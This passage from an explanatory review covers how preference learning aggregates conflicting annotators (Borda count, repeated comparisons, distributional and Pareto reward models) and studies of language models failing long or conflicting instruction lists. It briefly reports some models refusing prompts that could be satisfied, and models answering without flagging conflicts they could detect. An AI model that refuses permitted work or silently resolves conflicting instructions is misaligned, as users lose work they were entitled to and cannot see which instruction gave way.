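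The result can also depend on which answers the designer includes and how often each appears in comparisons. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. They looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from the responses. Most Borda rankings were stable, but changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, which has nothing to do with what people want, could alter the ranking for 306 questions (about a fifth) and the top option for 136.

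### What a disagreement means

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what anonymous choices reveal before anyone picks a way to combine them. The paper describes the responses to each question by three numbers. The first, $\mu$, is the share of people choosing A minus the share choosing B. The second, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement, or how much individuals' average choices differ. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the form had allowed it. The paper assumes that people forced to choose in such cases pick at random.

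Anonymous choices determine $\mu$ exactly. For the other two, they establish only that

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

and every combination within those limits fits the data equally well. With a 60–40 split, $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.8 and $\tau$ anything from 0 to 0.96. These three populations all produce the same split:

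| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20 always choose A, 80 have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A designer would want to treat the three populations differently. Personalised answers suit the first, averaging out the noise suits the second, and a clearer question might help the third. Asking some people the same question twice reveals $\tau$, which is twice the difference between the first two columns of figures. Letting people decline reveals $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining all three numbers requires both methods.

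In simulations, a learner received 512 anonymous choices per question and up to 64 of each richer kind of response. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably led it to the right treatment in all three cases. This has not been tested on real annotators, who may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference.

Asking the same person again also can't show why they keep choosing B. They may hold different values from other annotators or have read the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether some annotations reflect a stable preference at all, and proposes using annotators' inconsistency as a diagnostic.

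### How often to ask the same person

Knowing that forty people firmly prefer B doesn't reveal that they would lose 5. A learner can infer the strength of a preference from choices alone only if people's choices are noisy and it asks them the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times are needed to rank language models by average utility. They count repeats within a context, which is one user with one task.

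If a person chooses A with probability $p$, and $\beta = 1$, their reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This can be written as an endless sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the probability that A wins $k$ times in a row. A learner with $k$ answers from each person can estimate the average of $p^k$ across the population without knowing any one person's $p$ precisely. One answer per person therefore gives the first term of the sum, two answers give the first two, and so on. For someone with a true gap of 1, the running total is 0.46 after one term, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after three and 0.93 after five.

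The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats. If the closest two models differ in average utility by $\Delta$, the number of repeats needed grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. The obvious method does far worse because it estimates each person's gap separately, cuts off impossible values and takes the average, which introduces a bias that shrinks slowly. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of repeats this method needs, whereas the better methods need only a fixed number more.

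One of the better methods stops after a random number of answers and gives extra weight to the later terms to compensate. In a simulation with five models, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per context on average, though some contexts needed longer runs.

Existing datasets may not contain even a few repeats per person. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, which is fewer than three each on average. Those votes may also have been on different tasks, in which case they don't count as repeats.

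The result also assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that repeated answers are independent, and that everyone has the same known $\beta$. The 60–40 population doesn't satisfy these assumptions. Its members always give the same answer, so asking them again wouldn't show how much they care. Even if they chose noisily, with $\beta = 1$, five answers from each person would recover less than half of a gap of 5.

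A stronger assumption can replace some of the repeats. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how the weights are distributed across the population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses a model of this kind and scales everyone's weights to the same length. That scaling sets by assumption how strongly one person's preferences count against another's, which the 60–40 data did not determine.

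### Recording who answered

The impossibility theorem applies to anonymous data, so an obvious remedy is to record who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues add such information to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Their least demanding remedy needs only pairs of answers from the same person. From these pairs, the learner estimates how much reward gaps vary between people and approximately corrects DPO for that variance. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the responses that the middle type liked best, and the correction moved the result towards the responses with the highest average reward.

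If every type of user answers every comparison, the learner can in principle recover the best policy exactly by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. This works because the probabilities multiply. If people choose independently, the probability that they all pick A, divided by the probability that they all pick B, is $e$ raised to the sum of their reward gaps. In the summary example, the gaps between medium and long are −3, 1 and 1, which add up to −1. Unanimous votes for the long summary are therefore 2.7 times as common as unanimous votes for the medium one, which matches the long summary's higher total reward.

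The three users would all agree only about 9% of the time, though, and the method discards every other comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, every exact method of this direct kind must also discard all comparisons that aren't unanimous. The discarded share grows quickly with the number of types. If each of ten types were equally likely to choose either of two answers, all ten would agree in about one of every 500 comparisons.

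They tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To build the training data, they sampled the three users' choices repeatedly until all three agreed, which real annotators would be unlikely to tolerate. As a practical alternative, they suggest learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging them. This uses all the data, but it requires knowing the types and training extra models.

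Some methods avoid tracking individuals by assuming more about them. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the training objective so that only the direction of each choice matters. In simulations with artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. Aiyer and Shao point out that the method assumes people's reward gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, in which case the majority and the average favour the same answer. In the 60–40 population the gaps are lopsided, so the majority and the average favour different answers.

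*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers preferences partly from how long people take to choose. It relies on a psychological model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, which they reach sooner when one option is much better. The forty people who would lose 5 should therefore answer faster than the sixty who would gain 1, and the learner could estimate the average preference even from anonymous choices. This estimate depends on the model being right, and someone who answers late because they read slowly might be mistaken for indifferent.

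### Learning the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no information about annotators. Their model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the other predicts a probability for each fixed score level. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

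They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The learner's data did not show which criterion each annotator had used. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model's output did show that information was missing.

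They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A cautious learner ranks answers by a score near the bottom of each range, which penalises answers that divide the annotators:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
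| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious ranking, both distributional models scored the harmful answer higher more often than the standard model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from choosing to avoid controversial answers. Avoiding controversy is sensible for resisting jailbreaks, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant that ought to mention Pell Grants.

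A distributional model doesn't recover the average either. In the 60–40 example, the bell-curve version would still give A the higher mean, because a bell curve with 60% of its area above zero has a positive mean. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also shows that comparisons alone don't determine the means and variances, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Adding two judgments about each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent, would fix the scale under the bell-curve assumption.

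That assumption is doubtful. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that real annotators who disagree often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of spreading around a single peak. Its more flexible model produced distributions with several peaks more often when people strongly disagreed about an answer.

### Several policies instead of one

A distributional model also doesn't record which people object to what. Suppose a robot's route has two stretches, and each bothers half the office. If the same half objects to both, the route is unfair to them, whereas if a different half objects to each, everyone puts up with something. A model that gives each stretch its own range of scores would produce the same ranges in both cases.

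*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) keeps whole sets of preferences together by learning many policies at once. The method starts with a random collection of candidate policies and puts the recorded choices in a random order. It discards every candidate that disagrees with the first choice, then every remaining candidate that disagrees with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate them all. Repeating this with new orders, and slightly altering the survivors, produces a varied collection. Each survivor is Pareto-optimal among the candidates, meaning no other candidate satisfies all the same choices and more.

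They prove that the best policy for each group of like-minded people is Pareto-optimal if nobody makes mistakes. In tests on grid worlds, simulated robot arms and language models, their method served the hidden groups better than the comparison methods did, without being given the number of groups.

Because of the no-mistakes assumption, the method would keep two policies given the 60–40 data, one that chooses A and another that chooses B. That is right for the divided population but wrong for the 100 identical people, whose errors would look like a second group's preferences. Someone would also have to decide which policy each user gets.

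### Stating the context

Pitis and colleagues would rather make the context visible. Their system first works out what the user's situation is and then predicts which answer suits it. If $\Delta_c$ is the true difference in reward between two answers in context $c$, hats mark the learner's estimates, and $\hat c$ is the context it guesses, then its error is at most

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

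The first term is the error it would make even with the right context, and the second is the error added by guessing the wrong context. A more detailed context makes the first term easier to reduce but the second harder.

To test the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers changes with the context. Existing models improved when given the context but sometimes didn't fully account for it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tried. They could also infer a usable profile of a simulated user from 16 to 32 choices.

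This would help with the Pell Grants if students were willing to mention their family's income. It assumes that the relevant context can be put into words and that the learner gets it right. The examples were also written to make the preference easy to judge once the context was known. And it doesn't resolve cases where people in the same situation want different things.

### Is the Borda count good enough?

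Using the Borda count may not be a mistake. Every way of combining preferences is somebody's choice, and Halpern and colleagues make a case for this one. It favours widely acceptable answers over those that a smaller group is enthusiastic about, and it tends to rank polarising answers lower. It also limits how much anyone can gain by caring intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the Borda count but accept that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The losses of 5 in the example are assumed, and with real people it is hard to establish that one person's loss of 5 is five times as large as another's loss of 1.

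There are also alternatives to average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first answer.

These are good reasons for a designer to choose the Borda count deliberately, but they are a weaker defence of what training does by default. When there are only two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so it gives the forty people no protection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the rule can fail to pick an answer that would beat each of the others in a direct vote.

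It is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models often produce. Suppose someone adds a slightly clumsier version of B to the 60–40 example, and everyone prefers the original B to the copy. A beats each version 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and the copy 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Average utility also favours B in this example, but the copy would have put B first even if the forty had cared very little about the choice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but it requires someone to define how similar two answers are.

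Real reward models don't reliably follow the Borda count. The theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Many companies also reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training, which amounts to using a different voting rule.

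Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers do as well as possible in direct comparisons against any other policy's, instead of relying on a single score. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility each method achieves. As $\beta$ rises and people's choices become less noisy, this ratio grows at least in proportion to $\beta$ for the Borda winner, but only about half as fast as that lower bound for Nash learning. No method that gets one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio than Nash learning. But Nash learning would still always give A to the 60–40 population, because A wins the direct comparison.

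It makes more difference when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle rises rapidly towards one as the number of annotators grows. That result describes a mathematical model of annotators and doesn't establish how common cycles are in practice.

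Designers can avoid some of these choices by giving different people different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes several reward models that adapt to individual annotators or groups. It doesn't settle whether the goal should be an average, personal or group-specific reward, or when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify any of them. Personalisation would suit the students, since only some of them need to hear about Pell Grants, but it wouldn't help the laptop's owner and the colleague, because the robot can carry the cup along only one path.

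## Explanation five: language models lose track of many requirements

Suppose an email assistant answers each user separately, so that one user's wishes can't clash with another's. One user asks for an email of at most 120 words that gives the Thursday deadline in the first sentence, contains no exclamation marks, opens with a French greeting and follows four other simple rules. A competent writer could follow all eight rules, but the assistant's draft breaks three.

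Under the fifth explanation, when the learner is a language model, failures like this are the main problem in settings with many objectives, constraints and people. The user had clear motives, stated them and asked for nothing contradictory. But the model follows a smaller share of the requirements as the list grows, much as people overlook items in long lists. Asking the user more questions wouldn't help, because the model already has every requirement.

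The studies behind this explanation measure how well models follow stated requirements, not how well they infer unstated ones. They still matter for inference, because broken requirements make the user's next piece of feedback harder to interpret. If a response breaks three requirements and the user replies "that's not what I asked for", the complaint could be about one, two or all three of them, which gives seven possible combinations.

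The model may also misidentify its mistake. If it writes an email that is too long, it may have failed to infer that the user likes short emails, or it may have inferred this correctly and still written too much. In the second case, training on the user's complaint could change an estimate that was already right.

### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how quickly models become less likely to follow instructions as constraints are added. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, came out in August 2026 and has 36 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a particular letter, and starting each sentence with the last word of the one before. A generator combines between 1 and 12 constraints into a single request and discards combinations that it can show to be impossible.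 Short programs, rather than another model, check the answers. Testing fifteen models from eight families produced 369,753 checks.

With $k$ constraints in the prompt, the average share that models satisfied was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint therefore reduced the success rate to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

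The chance of satisfying every constraint at once fell much faster. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. With eleven, they met all of them in fewer than 2% of prompts.

A success rate of 40.7% means the average answer broke 4.7 of its eight constraints. If an answer breaks five constraints and the user complains without saying which, the complaint could refer to any of 31 combinations of them.

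Models often came close to meeting the constraints they failed. When told to use no word twice, they fully succeeded only 28% of the time, but their average score for partial compliance was 79%. They had evidently understood the constraint but failed to keep following it. Adding more constraints tended to reduce compliance most for constraints like this one, which need attention throughout the text, and barely reduced it for a ban on one particular word.

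### Why 40.7% doesn't multiply to 5.7%

Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulation. If constraints fail almost independently, the chance of satisfying all eight is roughly the product of their separate chances, which is small. However, raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives 0.08%, which is about 75 times too low.

The check fails because 40.7% is an average over very different models. If one model satisfies 90% of constraints and another satisfies 10%, their average is 50%, and 50% to the eighth power is 0.4%. But the first model would satisfy all eight constraints 43% of the time and the second almost never, so their average success rate would be about 22%.

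The real models differed nearly as much. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied 12.1%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for about three-quarters of that. Differences in difficulty between constraints can have the same effect as differences between models, if the easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts.

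Some of the remaining gap between 1.5% and 5.7% probably comes from answers that failed many constraints at once. Some models refused prompts that were possible to satisfy. Others didn't mark off their final answer as instructed, so the programs checked their reasoning as well. Across the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of constraints and met every constraint in 39.4% of prompts, so its answers were usually either entirely right or badly wrong. Vasileva attributes this pattern to the unmarked final answers rather than to a special ability to combine constraints.

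Otherwise, failures were only weakly correlated. The average correlation over 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two constraints always fail together. Even this weak correlation raises the chance of satisfying all eight constraints from 0.08% to about 0.5% in the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes.

The strongest correlations, of about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same property of the text. For example, one constraint sets the number of sentences, and another requires the sentences' first letters to spell a word. An answer with one sentence too few breaks both. A user who adds the missing sentence may repair both, and a learner can't infer which repair the user wanted, as with the cup.

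### Planning, correcting and trying again

To test whether models fail because they start writing without a plan, Vasileva made three models plan first and compared the results with a control that had the same amount of room to write. Planning made no consistent difference, and the strongest model did slightly worse with it.

Extra room did help. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on whole prompts first fell below 50% at three constraints, but with more room and no plan, that point moved to five. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to 16,384. Some of what looks like losing track of requirements is therefore running out of space.

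Vasileva also had three models check and revise their own answers. Success on whole prompts rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

In a third experiment, three models had five attempts at each prompt, and one fully correct answer counted as success. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The models' gains over a single attempt would then have peaked at 51 to 54 points, but they peaked at 22 to 24. The attempts used different words but often failed in the same way, so a user who asks again will often get the same mistakes.

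Revision and repeated attempts each let models handle one or two more constraints. Vasileva concludes that the only real remedy is to make models more reliable on each constraint.

### Accumulation or interference

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions at a time, drawn at random from a pool of 22 that programs could check. When given one instruction, each model followed it about 96% of the time. When given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

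They think this happens because particular instructions interfere with each other. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a rigid data format. It produced valid JSON, but using that format alone broke four of the other instructions, such as one to write everything in lower case.

They then tested all 231 pairs of instructions. Fifteen were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the two instructions' individual success rates predicted, though the true share may be slightly lower, since the paper's own 95% interval is 4.6% to 11.6%. The three models showed similar patterns of conflict, but the correlations between them were modest, at 0.23 to 0.28.

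Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept impossible combinations of instructions because real prompts contain them. This makes the decline they found hard to compare with Vasileva's. A random set of eight instructions from their pool contains 1.8 of the 15 impossible pairs on average, and a set of twenty contains 12.3. Much of the fall at twenty is therefore due to contradictory instructions, which are a separate explanation from losing track of requirements. Vasileva's generator removes most such conflicts before the test, so Vasileva was always likely to find less interference.

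The two papers also measure different things. Vasileva's correlations show whether two constraints fail in the same answers once both are in the prompt. Suppose a model obeys a bullet-point rule 90% of the time when it is the only rule, but 50% of the time when there is also a length rule, whether or not it obeys the length rule. The two outcomes are uncorrelated, even though the length rule has interfered with the bullet-point rule.

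Similar interference must be occurring in Vasileva's own data. The rate at which models satisfy each constraint falls to 41% when there are eight, whereas it would stay at 72% if failures only accumulated. Accumulation explains only why success on whole prompts falls faster than success on single constraints. The weak correlations make it unlikely that a few bad pairs of constraints are responsible, so each new constraint seems to make all the others a little harder to satisfy.

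### Is it the number or the difficulty?

A model could do worse on a longer list of requirements because it can't handle that many, or because satisfying them all is harder for anyone. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that nearly all earlier studies confuse the two. In one of them, two models kept every line of their code under 80 characters at least 97% of the time when this was the only rule. When five other style rules were added, one model did so 2% of the time and the other 20%. Those rules all constrain the same code, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the models' limits and how much from the harder task.

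The criticism applies to Vasileva's test as well. Vasileva showed that the constraints in longer prompts were no harder individually, but not that they were no harder together. The paper's list of excluded conflicts doesn't seem to rule out an impossible prompt that asks for five sentences, no repeated words, and each sentence starting with the last word of the one before. Only about 4% of random sets of eight constraints contain both the ban on repeated words and the rule about starting words, so this conflict can't explain much of the decline. Many other combinations may still be very hard, though.

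Kutomanov's solution is to give the model a meaningless string of nouns and a list of independent rules, such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Each rule applies to a different word and has exactly one correct result. Adding a rule therefore gives the model more to keep track of without changing the nature of the task.

Over 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of replacements correctly when texts were short and few words needed replacing. When every word needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19 rules. Most of the loss came from rules late in the list, which the model applied less reliably than early ones.

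So performance declines even when the rules are independent by design, which is good evidence for the fifth explanation. The decline also starts much later than in the other studies, which suggests that much of the decline in those studies comes from difficulty. But 95% is the success rate for a single replacement. If errors were independent, a model with 37 rules would make all 37 replacements correctly, one per rule, only 15% of the time.

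Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024, and warns that there is no reason to expect the same pattern in other models. Replacing nouns also requires no understanding of the text, so the result does not show that a model can follow only 37 preferences about emails.

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts, so nearly every task was known to be possible. They drew the constraints from a deliberately hard set and introduced them at different points in a conversation. Each program-checked task had only one to three constraints, but the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all of them in just 48.4% of tasks.

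Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one, whether their success rate with one was 16% or 41%. If failures were independent, the model at 41% would have succeeded about 17% as often with three constraints as with one, and the model at 16% about 3% as often. The difference may come from how the tasks were selected, since a set of three constraints was kept only if a strong model could satisfy them together.

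Xu and colleagues also found that models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and that ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones. The models seemed to retain what the user had said but had trouble fitting all of it into one answer, so repeating the constraints would probably not have helped much.

### Do stronger models escape?

Small improvements on each requirement make a large difference to the whole. If failures are independent, the arithmetic is as follows:

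| Reliability on each requirement | Chance of satisfying all eight | Number of requirements at which the chance of satisfying all falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 7 |
| 95% | 66% | 14 |
| 99% | 92% | 69 |

Newer models in Vasileva's test did much better than older ones from the same companies:

| Model | Constraints satisfied when there are eight | Number at which the model satisfies fewer than half of whole prompts |
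|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 24.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.9% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50.2% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3% | 6 |

Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed to write four times as much as the other models, which makes its results look better. GPT-5.5 had no such advantage, and with eight constraints it broke an average of 1.6, compared with 6.1 for GPT-5.2. A complaint about one of GPT-5.5's answers would therefore be far less ambiguous, because there are fewer broken constraints it could refer to.

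Stronger models also benefit less from having their instructions reorganized. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, grouping related ones, merging those that overlapped and adding a note on priorities where two conflicted. On sets of eight to twenty instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's. Strong models may already infer this structure from the original instructions. Even with the rewritten list, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the instructions when given twenty.

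Time to reason helps as well. In Xu and colleagues' test, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

The test with the most recent models is from October 2026. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked 17 models to draft documents under as many as 80 constraints. In most tasks, each constraint applied to one section, such as a requirement to write it in German. In the others, every constraint applied to the whole document. Scores are weighted averages over the constraints, with 1 as the maximum:

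| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Long lists of constraints had little effect on the strong models when each constraint applied to a particular section of a document. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more to the rest of the document. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. This is the clearest evidence that a long list is a serious problem mainly for weaker models. Some of these models already have stronger successors, which may do better.

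On constraints that apply to the whole document, however, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored lower than the much weaker GPT-5 nano, even though these tasks had far fewer constraints. The number of constraints doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding more to such tasks hardly changed the strong models' scores. Some constraints may have conflicted, since the generator didn't check a task's constraints against one another. The model that graded many of the answers also agreed only moderately well with human graders.

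If the difference is real, the wording of feedback matters. "Shorten the second paragraph" resembles the constraints that strong models handle well, while "keep the whole thing formal" resembles the ones they still get wrong.

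## Explanation six: conflicting instructions leave the right answer undefined

Even an assistant that could follow any list of compatible rules would fail when the rules conflict. Suppose a user asks in January for emails of at most 120 words. In March, after a client queries a bill, they ask the assistant to explain every figure it quotes. Then they request an email with twenty figures, which no writer could explain in 120 words.

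The sixth explanation is that requirements start to contradict one another as they multiply, so any answer breaks at least one and inference goes wrong. If the assistant writes 300 words and the user replies "too long", the user has put brevity ahead of explanation. Nobody wrote that priority down, and the user may not have had one until they saw the draft. If the assistant had stopped at 120 words, the same user might have complained about missing explanations. Either complaint would look like evidence of a settled preference to a system learning from it.

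When instructions conflict, no right answer exists for the model to find, unlike when it breaks rules that are compatible. One person can cause this problem by giving conflicting instructions, whereas disagreement between annotators requires at least two people.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of requirements. A list of $n$ requirements contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten requirements and 190 for twenty. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of conflicting, a list of ten would contain at least one conflict 36% of the time, and a list of twenty 85% of the time.

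### Hard and soft conflicts

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call two instructions a hard conflict if nobody could follow both, and a soft conflict if following both is difficult but possible. They point out that a conflict can also involve three instructions, such as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence. With invented numbers:

| Total words | Sentences | Words in each sentence | Result |
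|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 | At least 10 | At least 5 | Easy |
| At most 120 | At least 10 | At least 12 | Possible only with ten sentences of exactly 12 words |
| At most 120 | At least 10 | At least 15 | Impossible, because it takes at least 150 words |

Any two of the limits in the last row are compatible. For example, ten sentences of 12 words would satisfy the first two, and eight sentences of 15 words would satisfy the first and last. A developer who checked the instructions in pairs would find no conflict.

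A complaint about a soft conflict may only mean that the assistant should have tried harder. In a hard conflict, trying harder won't help, so the complaint has to be about which rule should give way. The user may not know which kind of conflict they've created, and could word the complaint the same way in both cases.

### Measuring conflict

Elder and colleagues put together 538 requests, each with ten instructions that programs could check. They chose the details to avoid contradictions, so a request for three paragraphs never came with a limit of fewer than 30 words. They then removed instructions at random to make shorter versions.

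To measure conflict, they gave a model two instructions at a time from the same request and sampled several responses. If $c_{ij}$ is the share of responses that broke instruction $i$, instruction $j$ or both, the conflict score for a request with $k$ instructions is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, so dividing the score by $k-1$ gives the average for a single pair:

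| Instructions | Pairs | Conflict score | Average for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

The score rises more than eightfold because each instruction in a longer list has more others to clash with. The average score per pair hardly changes.

The score probably overstates conflict, though, because it also counts ordinary mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of its instructions when it received two. If its failures were unrelated, it would fail at least one of the two 23% of the time ($1 - 0.88^2$), so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of the 0.24 score. Anand and Chattaraj allowed for ordinary mistakes when they tested pairs of instructions, and found interference in only about 12% of possible pairs.

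Requests with higher conflict scores had lower compliance. The correlation was −0.79 with two instructions and −0.37 with ten. With two, a correlation is almost inevitable because both measures count failures on the same pair. Elder and colleagues suggest that the correlation weakens partly because some conflicts involve three or more instructions, and partly because models struggle with the number of instructions itself. When they stopped screening out contradictions, the average conflict score for ten instructions rose by only 18%.

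### Models often detect conflicts without mentioning them

If assistants pointed out contradictions, users could settle them before they led to misleading feedback. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants do this. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and had GPT-4o add six kinds of constraint to each. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted existing ones, such as "at least 10 sentences" for an email that already had to contain exactly five. Two people corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They rejected vague clashes, such as "brief" against 150–200 words. Adding one contradictory constraint at a time to the end of a request produced 864 requests, each with a single conflict.

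The best models did well when the researchers asked them directly whether a request contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. A model that answered "yes" every time would score about 67%, roughly what Gemini 1.5 Flash scored. Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind and 74.6% when they weren't.

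When the models weren't told to check for conflicts, they usually didn't mention them. On requests with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it mentioned them only 45% of the time, asking the user to clarify in 36% of cases and choosing a resolution itself in 9%. When told to check for conflicts, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, but also on 40% of requests with none.

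These are older models, but *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) found much the same with 14 open-weight models. When two instructions clashed and the model followed one of them, it flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies.

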